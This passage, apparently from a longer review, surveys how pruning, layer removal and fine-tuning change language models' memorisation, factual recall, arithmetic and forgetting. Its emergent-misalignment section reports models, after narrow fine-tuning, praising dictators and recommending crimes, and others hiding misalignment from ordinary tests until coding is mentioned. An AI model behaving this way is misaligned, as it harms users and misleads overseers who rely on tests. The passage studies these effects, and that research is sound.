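3. Find the eigenvectors of both, which are the independent patterns in the inputs (vⱼ, with strengths μⱼ) and in the gradients (uᵢ, with strengths λᵢ). Then rewrite the weights as W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
4. Rank the components by estimated curvature, λᵢμⱼ. Keep the highest until they make up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

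Each component responds to one input pattern and writes one output pattern. Its estimated curvature is the product of two strengths: how common the input pattern is and how strongly the error depends on the output. If the input strengths were 3 and 1 and the output strengths were 4 and 1, the four components would have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. Keeping 60 per cent of the total curvature would then mean keeping only the first component.

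Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training text is public. After searching for the best settings, they kept 60 per cent of the curvature in two feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32. They tested recitation by giving the model 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checking whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested it on famous quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings, and here it had to supply the last eight tokens.

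| Method | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Removing low-curvature components | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Removing small singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove, and it worked much less well on quotations outside those examples. Dropping the smallest singular values of the weight matrices, which requires no text, worked almost as well as the curvature method in this model. Memorised text therefore seems to depend on weak, little-used parts of the matrices, and curvature is not the only way to find them.

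Another test used image classifiers that had learned random labels for a tenth of their training images. A network can get such labels right only by memorising them. Removing low-curvature components reduced the share of random labels the network reproduced from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, and it then gave the true label for 66.5 per cent of those images. The network had apparently learned enough about the classes to recognise most of these images, but the memorised labels had overridden that knowledge.

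### What else the curvature edit removed

The edited language model kept very different shares of its original scores on different kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The clearest comparison uses TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Accuracy fell from 78.0 to 64.8 per cent without a supporting text, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 per cent with one. The intact model was almost equally accurate on both versions, so the larger drop without a text probably comes from having to retrieve the fact from the weights.

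The score on GSM8K's math word problems fell from 67.5 to 44.7 per cent. On a problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model reproduced the original's reasoning word for word up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, then gave 220 instead of 260. Not all of its answers stayed so close to the original's, but two other tests also suggest that the edit impaired calculation. Accuracy fell from 29.2 to 11.6 per cent on multi-step arithmetic and from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent on counting objects.

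Results for logical reasoning vary more than the table suggests. On a test of whether arguments are valid, accuracy fell from 54 to 52 per cent, but it could not have fallen far, because guessing would give 50. Accuracy had much more room to fall on two other tasks, yet it rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent on Boolean expressions such as "not True and False" and stayed above 82 per cent on a puzzle about who is lying.

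Merullo and colleagues tuned the edit on memorised passages and general performance, not on these tasks, so the losses are side effects. They suggest that arithmetic suffers either because the model memorised many sums or because it calculates them with precise machinery it uses for little else. Both would show low average curvature, and the experiment can't distinguish them. The curvature also depends on the sample of text. A sample with far more arithmetic would give more weight to the directions used for arithmetic, and the edit might then spare them.

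Rarity matters within factual recall. The model kept nearly all its accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but lost 78 per cent of its accuracy on the relation between companies and their chief executives. The ranking of relations came from an earlier OLMo model and was only a proxy for frequency. Still, a method that removes what few texts use should affect rare facts first.

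### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

The difference between recalling a fact and finding it in a text was known before the curvature study. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned four language models with 13 to 33 billion weights using SparseGPT, which removes weights and adjusts the rest to keep each layer's output as close as possible to the original. The table gives the largest share of weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5 per cent of its original value.

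| Task | Share of weights removed |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts (two data sets) | 30% and 40% |
| Finding answers in a supplied text (two data sets) | 50% and 60% |
| Using a text that contradicts known facts | 70% |
| Learning a rule from 32 examples in the prompt (three kinds of rule) | 60%, 60% and 70% |

Guessing inflates the result in the last row, because two of the three rules sort inputs into only two groups. But the tasks with supplied texts require written answers, and performance on them also held up under much heavier pruning than recall did.

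A supplied text might simply give the right answer a larger margin. Jin and colleagues made one of the rules much harder and checked that difficulty didn't explain the robustness of rule learning, but they did not match margins across the other tasks. However, when the text contradicted a known fact, pruning sometimes improved accuracy, by 9.7 per cent in one model, which general fragility can't easily explain. Presumably pruning weakened the stored fact, which had competed with the one in the prompt.

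They suggest that a model needs more weights for each additional fact, while a single general procedure can handle information in the prompt. Models that were small from the start had a similar weakness. Replacing a model of 30 billion weights with one of 13 billion harmed recall, but a model of 6.7 billion was still good enough for questions with a supporting text. The pattern may therefore come more from limited capacity than from damage.

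Pruning only the feed-forward layers harmed recall more than pruning the same share of the attention layers, while the effects on rule learning were similar. The feed-forward layers in that model contain about twice as many weights, so pruning the same share removes about twice as many. But if that were the only reason for the difference in recall, rule learning should have suffered more as well.

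Merullo and colleagues have since found the same gap between recall and reading with a different kind of damage. They also found that calculation is fragile and that rare facts account for much of the loss in recall.

### Removing layers

Removing layers at first seemed to leave knowledge remarkably intact. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for blocks of layers whose output was almost the same as their input. If x is the list of numbers entering the block and y is the list leaving it, they measured

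distance = (1/π) arccos(x·y / |x||y|),

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. They removed the block with the smallest distance, usually deep in the network, and then retrained the model briefly on ordinary web text.

Llama-2 models kept nearly all their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, until 45 to 55 per cent of their layers had been removed. Accuracy then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. For Qwen models, the drop came at about 20 per cent. But the error in predicting the next token rose from the first layers removed and kept rising smoothly past the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

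Part of this discrepancy comes from the scoring. If the probability of the right option falls from 0.7 to 0.4 while the other three rise to 0.2 each, the model still gets the question right, but its prediction error, −ln(p), rises from 0.36 to 0.92. Multiple-choice accuracy falls only when another option overtakes the right one. The curve after the collapse is probably smooth because most words on a web page depend on grammar and nearby words, and few depend on the kind of knowledge that MMLU tests.

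Scores on two other tests, GSM8K and HellaSwag (a test of common sense), fell as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers store knowledge and deeper ones do more complex computation. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*. They also found that most layers looked dispensable when they compared the probabilities of given answers, but that middle and deep layers were essential when the model had to write.

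Small losses in accuracy compound over long answers. If the chance of getting each step right falls from 99 to 95 per cent, the chance of getting all eight steps of an answer right falls from 92 to 66 per cent. This could explain much of the loss on GSM8K, but it can't explain every early loss, because HellaSwag is multiple-choice.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested arithmetic without the extra steps. They removed one layer at a time and gave the model 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, checking only the first token of the answer. Removing certain middle layers of a Llama model sharply reduced accuracy even on these problems, so the model had lost some ability to calculate. In a Qwen model, removing layer 23 greatly increased the number of unmatched brackets in code. News summaries stayed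 largely stable in all three models tested, except where removing a layer garbled the text in general.

Repetition didn't explain these failures, since the text was still mostly coherent near the sharpest losses in mathematics and coding. By contrast, a Mistral model with one layer removed gave a valid answer and then kept rambling.

The losses were also hard to repair. After removing a quarter of the layers, Shrestha and colleagues retrained the models on answers written by the intact versions. The Llama model recovered about 91 per cent of its scores on multiple-choice tests but only 63 per cent on tests of writing, coding and mathematics. Some of this gap is due to guessing, which would average about 32 per cent on the seven multiple-choice tests. If the intact model scored 70 per cent, its recovery above chance would be about 84 per cent. Even when they retrained every weight on GSM8K's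 training problems, Llama scored only 51.5 per cent on that test, compared with 79.3 per cent when intact.

Calculation is fragile in all these studies, but their results conflict on where a model keeps its knowledge. The curvature edit to layers 23 to 25 reduced recall of facts by 14 to 26 per cent and left most logical reasoning intact, which suggests that facts do not depend only on shallow layers. Differences between the tests may explain the conflict. Recognising a fact among four options is easier than producing it, and GSM8K combines reasoning with arithmetic, so a drop in its score after layer removal is weak evidence that the deep layers are needed for reasoning in general. The sensitive layers also differed between the models that Shrestha and colleagues tested.

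### Kinds of computation, rarity and difficulty

The curvature edit and BalancedSubnet did similar overall harm, with perplexities of 22.8 and 23.6 afterward, but left the model with different abilities. This suggests that the order in which a model loses abilities depends on the kind of damage.

| Task | Intact | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
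| Recalling facts (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Judging statements about sport | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Choosing the right order of adjectives | 77.2% | 72.8% | 58.8% |

A single scale of difficulty can't explain this reversal. The BalancedSubnet results need some caution because that edit made the model repeat the word "measure" endlessly after memorised text and sometimes after ordinary text. The model's losses on sport and adjectives may therefore be failures to produce a usable answer. The curvature edit didn't cause this general breakdown, so its effect on arithmetic and recall is better evidence that these abilities use different parts of the weights from logical reasoning.

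The losses depended more on the kind of computation a question required than on its subject. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the intact model scored 26.1 per cent on both business and computer science. After the curvature edit, it scored 20.4 per cent on business and 26.3 per cent on computer science. Mathematics fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while psychology rose slightly. Many of the business questions involve calculations, which would explain why business declined along with mathematics. Because business and computer science started with the same score, the intact model's accuracy can't explain why business declined and computer science didn't, though answer margins might.

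Rarity and difficulty matter more among items that need the same kind of computation, as the chief executives and the ImageNet exemplars suggest. The distinction is not sharp, because most particular sums are rare in text, and rarity could partly explain why arithmetic is fragile.

None of these experiments tests whether a model loses related facts together. A model that forgets chief executives before largest cities is losing rare facts before common ones, which would happen even if it stored every fact separately. To test for structure among concepts, a researcher could choose facts about birds, fish and tools with equal frequencies and answer margins, then compress the model repeatedly, using a different sample of text each time. If the model organises these facts by meaning, losing a fact about robins should raise the chance of losing one about owls more than the chance of losing one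 about hammers.

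## Finding what fine-tuning makes a model forget

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights to improve particular answers, unlike pruning and quantization, which change them to save memory. The new examples determine how the weights move, so a researcher might hope to compare them with the old examples and predict which abilities the network will lose.

### How one update changes an old answer

In training, "loss" means the network's error on an example. Let L_old be the loss on something the network already knows and L_new the loss on a new example. The gradient ∇L lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases. One step of gradient descent moves the weights θ against the gradient of the new example:

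θ′ = θ − η∇L_new,

where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the old loss changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the weights:

change in L_old ≈ ∇L_old · (θ′ − θ) = −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new.

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the inner product is positive, learning the new answer also improves the old one. If it is negative, learning the new answer harms the old one. If the two answers depend on different weights, the inner product is near zero and the old answer hardly changes.

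Suppose a simple network predicts whether something can fly by adding up one weight for each of its features: 0.3 for feathers, 0.3 for a beak, 0.3 for a red breast and 0 for flippers. Its output is 0.9 for a robin, close to the correct value of 1, but 0.6 for a penguin, which should get 0. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1, one training step on the penguin lowers the weights for feathers, beak and flippers by 0.06 each. The robin's output therefore falls to 0.78, although the step didn't use a robin. The output for a hammer stays the same, because a hammer has none of these features.

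The first-order estimate of the rise in the robin's loss is 0.012. The actual rise is 0.0192, because the slope of the loss gets steeper during the step. The estimate is least reliable for the examples a network fits best, because the slope there is close to zero. If the robin's output had been exactly 1, the estimate would have been zero, but the loss would still have risen by 0.0072.

Even so, it predicts the most damage to old items that share weights with the new material but need different answers. Learning about penguins should damage knowledge of other birds more than knowledge of tools, while learning that sparrows fly should improve knowledge of robins.

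### Forgetting in smaller networks

In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. It quickly lost the old sums as it learned the new ones. Researchers have since called this catastrophic forgetting.

Networks also forget during ordinary training, when the data don't change. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often an image classifier got a training picture right and later got it wrong. The classifier never forgot some pictures but repeatedly forgot others, which were often unusual or mislabelled. This recurring pattern could arise because some pictures are harder to learn, without any relation between concepts.

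Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found evidence that forgetting also depends on how similar the old and new tasks are. Their networks forgot most when the tasks were moderately similar. A possible reason, based on the first-order estimate, is that very different tasks use different weights and very similar tasks need the same answers, so conflict is most likely between those extremes.

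### New tasks and the old texts they damage

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, tested whether language models forget in a similarly orderly way. They fine-tuned OLMo models separately on 85 tasks, such as translation and question answering, and measured how much worse each fine-tuned model had become at predicting 141,876 passages from its original training data. They put the results in a matrix with one row per task and one column per passage.

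They then fitted a few patterns to the matrix, as in the low-rank fits described earlier. A single pattern explained more than half of the variance. Much of the forgetting was therefore like general damage to texts, some of which are more fragile than others. Three patterns explained more than 69 per cent of the variance.

In a comparison with 19 tasks, three patterns explained more than 88 per cent of the variance in forgetting in the older Pythia and MPT models, but only about 75 per cent in OLMo-7B and 65 per cent in OLMo2. Jin and Ren suggest that models with broader knowledge forget in more varied ways. They tested this with small networks that had learned to read digits rotated by 0 to 90 degrees. When the networks learned a new angle outside this range, one pattern explained more than 80 per cent of the variance. For new angles inside the range, it explained only about 50 per cent,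 so what the networks forgot depended more on which angle they were learning.

Jin and Ren also tried to predict the losses from tasks they had not used for fitting. For each task, they measured the damage to just 30 old texts and predicted the damage to the rest. They compared the low-rank method with a simpler one that adds the task's overall harm to the text's fragility, and with one that compares the content of the new and old texts. The table gives the prediction errors for held-out tasks of familiar kinds. These errors are comparable only within a row.

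| Model | Harm plus fragility | Low-rank patterns | Content of the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2.81 | 2.80 | 2.81 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.40 | 7.14 | 7.44 |
| MPT-7B | 13.33 | 10.41 | 13.86 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 15.57 | 13.74 | 13.94 |

The low-rank patterns reduced the error by 22 per cent in MPT-7B but by less than 4 per cent in the two OLMo models without instruction training. For unfamiliar kinds of task, using them gave slightly worse predictions for OLMo-7B-Instruct than the simple method did. Much of the forgetting can therefore be predicted from which texts are fragile and how harmful a task is, and the extra patterns sometimes add little.

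The patterns are also hard to interpret. Jin and Ren looked at the tasks and old texts that contributed most to each of the first four patterns in two OLMo models. In OLMo-1B, one pattern was strongest for three tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, so similar tasks did similar damage. In OLMo-7B, one pattern was strongest for texts from Stack Overflow, a programming website. No other pattern was specific to one source of text. But Jin and Ren sorted the old texts only by source, such as Wikipedia or Reddit, so they could easily have missed a pattern that affected all the passages about birds.

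Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed gave nearly the same losses (correlation 0.94, for eight tasks), so the losses are not just noise. No one has yet found a relation between the tasks and the texts that explains these losses.

The first-order estimate, the inner product of the gradients, also predicted forgetting poorly. Its correlation with the actual forgetting was only 0.061, which would account for less than 0.4 per cent of the variance. One possible reason is that the estimate assumes a single small step, while most of the fine-tuning runs lasted 1,000 steps. Jin and Ren also tried the inner product between the old text's gradient and the total change in the weights, which doesn't require predicting how training will change them. That correlation was −0.003. This suggests that the losses on the old text didn't change linearly with the weights, although Jin and Ren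 also compressed the gradients to save memory, which adds some error.

### From one step to a whole run

The estimate can be very accurate near the starting point and still fail to predict forgetting. Su and Zhang (2026) showed this in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* with 64 protected facts at a time. They used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights, as SCALPEL does. For each fact they tracked the answer margin, which falls below zero when the model forgets the fact.

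The researchers nudged the model's weights slightly during a trial run, repeated the rest of the run, and recorded how each margin changed. They used these changes to predict the effects of new small nudges, and the predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.974 to 0.998. But five preregistered predictions of forgetting all failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as any they had used to check the method.

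Su and Zhang therefore tried to find out which facts would be safe. For facts that survive the trial run, their formula bounds the probability that another run, with the same data in a different order, would make the model forget them:

probability ≤ exp(−(a − R)² / 2(V + c(a − R)/3)).

Here a is the smallest margin during the trial run, minus a small allowance. V is the estimated variance of the random disturbances to the margin, and c is the largest disturbance a single step could cause. R measures how much the margin's sensitivity to the weights changes during the run. The formula applies only if R is smaller than a.

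With made-up values of a = 1, V = 0.05 and c = 0.05, the bound is 0.06 per cent if the sensitivity stays constant (R = 0) and 12 per cent if R = 0.5. If R reaches 1, the formula gives no guarantee, however wide the initial margin.

Su and Zhang tested the bound in 112 combinations of model, facts, learning rate and random seed. When they ignored changes in sensitivity by setting R to zero, the model forgot some facts significantly more often than the bound allowed in 14 of the combinations. All 34 of these facts had an R at least as large as a. When they included R, the bound never failed. It put the risk of forgetting below 5 per cent for about 24 per cent of the facts, and the models did not forget any of these in 34,256 checks.

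The mathematical guarantee covers only a simplified linear version of the model, so these tests are the main reason to trust it. It is also very conservative, because most facts with a large R survived too. For the study of concepts, the main lesson is that forgetting depends on an item's margin and on how stable its sensitivity is. Fine-tuning could therefore make a model forget one fact about birds and keep another, even if the model stores the two close together.

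### Full models, fast training and missing reminders

What a model forgets also depends on how much text it was trained on before fine-tuning. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English and Spanish text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish alone. A model first trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the same kind of model trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could not, even when the researchers penalised changes to its earlier predictions. It had little spare capacity, so learning more Spanish meant losing some English.

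When a model has enough capacity, a lower learning rate reduces forgetting but slows training. Replay, which mixes old material into the new training, also reduces forgetting. Marek and colleagues found that a language model can generate this material itself. They taught a model with two million weights to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. It forgot nothing when its training on each new task also included examples it had generated before that task began.

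The method also worked with a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which the researchers fine-tuned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. This training lowered the model's accuracy on science and general knowledge. But when they penalised changes in its predictions on text it had generated, the decline almost disappeared.

These results make it harder to infer shared concepts from forgetting. The small model had enough capacity for both addition and digit reversal, but it lost addition when it learned to reverse digits because nothing in the new training preserved it. A researcher who saw only the loss might have concluded that the two tasks conflict because they use the same parts of the network, or even that they share a concept.

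Forgetting in a full model may be more informative. When the deep linear network described earlier had too few neurons, it lost the weakest patterns and kept the broad ones. An overfull language model might also lose its fine distinctions first, but Marek and colleagues measured only its total error on English, so we can't tell from their experiment.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the new data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations that were not about programming. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a set of 48 that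 the researchers had chosen in advance.

Betley and colleagues then presented nearly identical insecure code as material for a security course. The model trained on this version showed much less misalignment, so training on insecure code could not have been the whole cause. The two versions differed in the apparent intention of whoever wrote the code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause misalignment. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of that training can't be the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment in four families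 of models.

These comparisons rule out some kinds of general damage as the cause. If fine-tuning on any advice made a model malicious, correct advice would have done so too. But the comparisons don't explain why the model connects insecure code with dictators. One possible explanation is that it has learned a broad distinction between kinds of character, and that training on bad answers makes it act like a malicious character.

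To look for this distinction, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activity into about 2.1 million features. They found the features that had become more active after training on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened them one at a time. The feature with the largest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models in their main comparison from the aligned ones.

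A single feature doesn't explain everything, however. Several other influential features concerned sarcasm and fiction. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas strengthening a satire feature did increase factual errors. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. These models seem to combine several related kinds of character in different proportions.

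The distinction probably exists before the fine-tuning. Nadaf had an unmodified Qwen model with 14 billion weights read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as carefully cautious. The answers were identical, so the difference in the model's activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The directions that captured this difference in four unrelated subjects, one of them code, overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would. The directions for style overlapped even more, but about 82 per cent of the core shared by the persona directions lay outside the core shared by the style directions.

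Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions made no difference. When Nadaf added the directions to the unmodified model, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. But removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was trained on. The broad misalignment may have failed to appear because training on the bad advice had no effect, which would be weaker evidence that these directions link the narrow behaviour to the broad misalignment.

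Nadaf used the first-order estimate to calculate how much the first training step would favour misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code favoured them more than the same code with an educational purpose did for 69 per cent of the questions. However, the difference was only about 7 per cent of the effect common to both kinds of training, and ordinary friendly chat scored higher than insecure code. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on educational code 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. The original contrast between the two kinds of code therefore did not appear in this model's behaviour, and the size of the first step's effect is a poor guide to which training data are dangerous.

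Separately trained models may also use some of the same parts. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a smaller Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the model's activity towards a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. If the top fives had been random, the chance of all three models sharing even one head would have been below 0.1 per cent. They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

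| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads are a useful control because they came from the same layers as the chosen ones. But the test had only nine questions, and all three models started from the same original model. The shared heads may be ones that many kinds of fine-tuning can easily change, and Li and Subramani's results show that even unrelated tasks use many of the same heads. Haseeb and Tahir made the same replacement in a model trained on harmless medical advice and found almost no change, but that model had no misalignment to remove.

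The origin of the distinction is less certain. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They then searched a million web documents for the texts most closely related to those features and found many stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that models learn about malicious characters from ordinary text, though it doesn't prove that these stories created the features.

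Whatever the misaligned models have in common affects some of their answers more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict how a model would answer each question after fine-tuning from its activity on that question beforehand.

### Misalignment that is really incoherence

Some apparent cases of emergent misalignment look like general damage. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code and answers written by people, it sometimes became both misaligned and incoherent within five to ten steps, even when the data was harmless. The two problems increased together. Among models whose answers were nearly all coherent, misalignment was below 1 per cent. A tester who scored only misalignment might have thought that the harmless data had taught the model to be malicious.

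Most studies therefore score coherence separately and ignore incoherent answers. Models fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice still give misaligned answers among the coherent ones, which is another reason to think the misalignment reflects something the model has learned.

The misalignment is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. The model had probably kept its knowledge of how to behave well, because so few examples could hardly have rebuilt a large body of lost knowledge. But standard tests can miss misalignment that remains. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on insecure code mixed with examples of good behaviour. They looked aligned in ordinary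 tests but gave misaligned answers when the instructions mentioned coding, and did so more often when the training data contained more insecure code.

A learned distinction between kinds of character therefore best explains the main effect, with general damage adding to the misalignment in some models. The effect is weaker evidence about other concepts. A model that becomes malicious on every subject after fine-tuning on insecure code doesn't necessarily store code, medicine and politics together, because it may only use the same features to determine what sort of speaker is answering.

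### Junk text and skipped reasoning

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) is a harder case because its training data contain no obviously wrong answers. Xing, Hong and colleagues trained four language models on Twitter posts. The junk posts were short and popular, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies or reposts. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. Both sets contained about 1.2 million tokens. The researchers then gave every model the same brief training in following instructions.

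The table shows the results for one of the models, Llama 3 8B Instruct. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions, and RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. In variable tracking, one of RULER's tasks, the model has to find every variable with a given value.

| Training posts | ARC-Challenge, with reasoning | ARC-Challenge, direct answers | RULER | Variable tracking |
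|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 47.5 | 93.9 | 98.3 |
| All control | 72.1 | 46.2 | 89.7 | 86.3 |
| Half junk | 69.3 | 43.4 | 80.0 | 59.4 |
| All junk | 57.2 | 41.6 | 71.0 | 22.4 |

The control posts also did some harm, so the model trained on junk should be compared with the one trained on control posts, not with the original. This matters even more for the personality tests. The model's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after the junk posts and to 39.7 after the control posts, so about half of the increase had nothing to do with junk.

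Xing and colleagues used another language model to sort the wrong answers on ARC-Challenge by type, and found that most involved skipped reasoning. In 84 per cent of its failures, the junk-trained model gave no reasoning before its answer. This could be a habit it picked up from short posts, in which case it might still be able to reason. But the other models they examined also gave no reasoning in more than 70 per cent of their failures, so this is partly an ordinary feature of wrong answers.

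Skipped reasoning can't explain all the losses, because the junk-trained model also did worse when it answered directly. Assuming that guessing gets 25 per cent of the questions right, its score above chance was 22 per cent lower than the control model's on direct answers and 32 per cent lower with reasoning. The fall was even larger in variable tracking, which mainly requires the model to find information in a long text. Training on very short posts might weaken this ability directly, because such posts give a model no practice in using distant information.

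The popularity of the posts matters as well as their length. When Xing and colleagues chose posts by popularity alone, the gap between junk and control on ARC-Challenge with reasoning was 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 when they chose by length alone. On RULER, the gap was larger for length (16.9 points) than for popularity (13.7). A single kind of general damage would not easily explain why popularity had more effect on one ability and length had more effect on the other.

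The researchers also tried to restore the missing reasoning. When the damaged model criticised and rewrote its own answers, it skipped fewer steps but made even more mistakes overall. When a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, provided the criticism, the rate of skipped reasoning came close to normal after six rounds. But GPT-4o-mini also supplied some of the missing facts and logic, so the improvement doesn't show that the damaged model could still reason well.

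More training helped only partly. Even after 50,000 instruction-following examples, the best result on ARC-Challenge with reasoning was 17.3 points below the original model's. Training on the control posts had lowered the score by 5.1 points, so training on posts of any kind may account for some of that gap. Even allowing for that, the recovery was less complete than with emergent misalignment, which 120 examples almost removed, although the two studies used different models and measured very different things.

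Brain rot therefore seems to combine a learned habit of answering too quickly with a more general decline in using long texts. Xing and colleagues did not look for an internal feature like the toxic persona. A researcher could look for one by comparing the model's activity on junk and control posts, then weakening the features that differ most. If weakening them restored both reasoning and variable tracking, a single learned style would explain both losses well. If it restored only reasoning, the decline in using long texts would need a separate explanation.

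## Checking whether a lost ability is erased or only suppressed

After fine-tuning, a language model may get every question about birds wrong and still have the knowledge to answer them. Suppose that before fine-tuning, it responds to a description of a robin by giving "robin" 5 points, "sparrow" 3 and "hammer" 1. If fine-tuning on texts about tools adds 6 points to every tool's score, "hammer" wins with 7. But the model still scores "robin" 2 points above "sparrow", so the fine-tuning has suppressed its knowledge of birds without erasing it. If the knowledge were gone, the model would give "robin" and "sparrow" the same score for any description. An accuracy test would give the same result in both cases.

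### Three checks and their weaknesses

One way to check is to look for the information inside the model. A researcher records the model's activations while it reads about birds, then trains a probe, which is a simple classifier, to identify each bird from the activations. The probe can succeed even if the model has lost the concept, because with enough labelled examples it can learn that "red" and "breast" go with robins. Repeating the procedure on a model that never learned about birds shows how much of the probe's success comes from this. The probe can also fail when the knowledge survives in a form that a simple classifier can't read. Even when the probe succeeds because the model has kept the knowledge, that doesn't show that the model still uses it.

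A researcher can test whether a model still uses a concept by mentioning it in the prompt and asking for something else that depends on it. If the prompt describes a robin in a garden and the model correctly answers that the animal has two legs, it has probably used the fact that a robin is a bird. The prompt must not give the answer away, and the answer must be hard to guess. A wrong answer may not mean that the model has lost the concept, because fine-tuning may have changed how it answers questions in general.

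The remaining check is to retrain the model and measure how quickly the ability returns. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured human memory in a similar way in 1885, by how much time he saved when he relearned a list. The retrained model has to be compared with one that never had the ability but is otherwise as similar as possible, because general skills also speed up learning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used concept erasure to remove knowledge, and much of it came back after training on related text. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell how much of that was recovery and how much was new learning. A model that still has the knowledge can also relearn slowly, because the training first has to undo the suppression.

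### Deleting half the rules of a grammar

Luo, Lee and colleagues used all three checks in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts from one of 24 root symbols. A rule replaces the root with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and after four levels of rules there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol had six interchangeable replacement pairs. No two symbols shared a pair, so a network that has learned the rules can work backwards from the tokens to the symbols that produced them. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences, far too many to memorise.

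Each symbol in this grammar counts as a concept here because the network has to recognise it in many different strings of tokens. The researchers deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level, then fine-tuned the network on sequences that used only the other three. They added no new rules and did not penalise the network for using the deleted ones.

At first, about half of the rules in the network's own sequences were deleted ones. That share soon fell to nearly zero, starting with the lowest level, which produces the tokens, and ending with the root. The time it took was roughly proportional to

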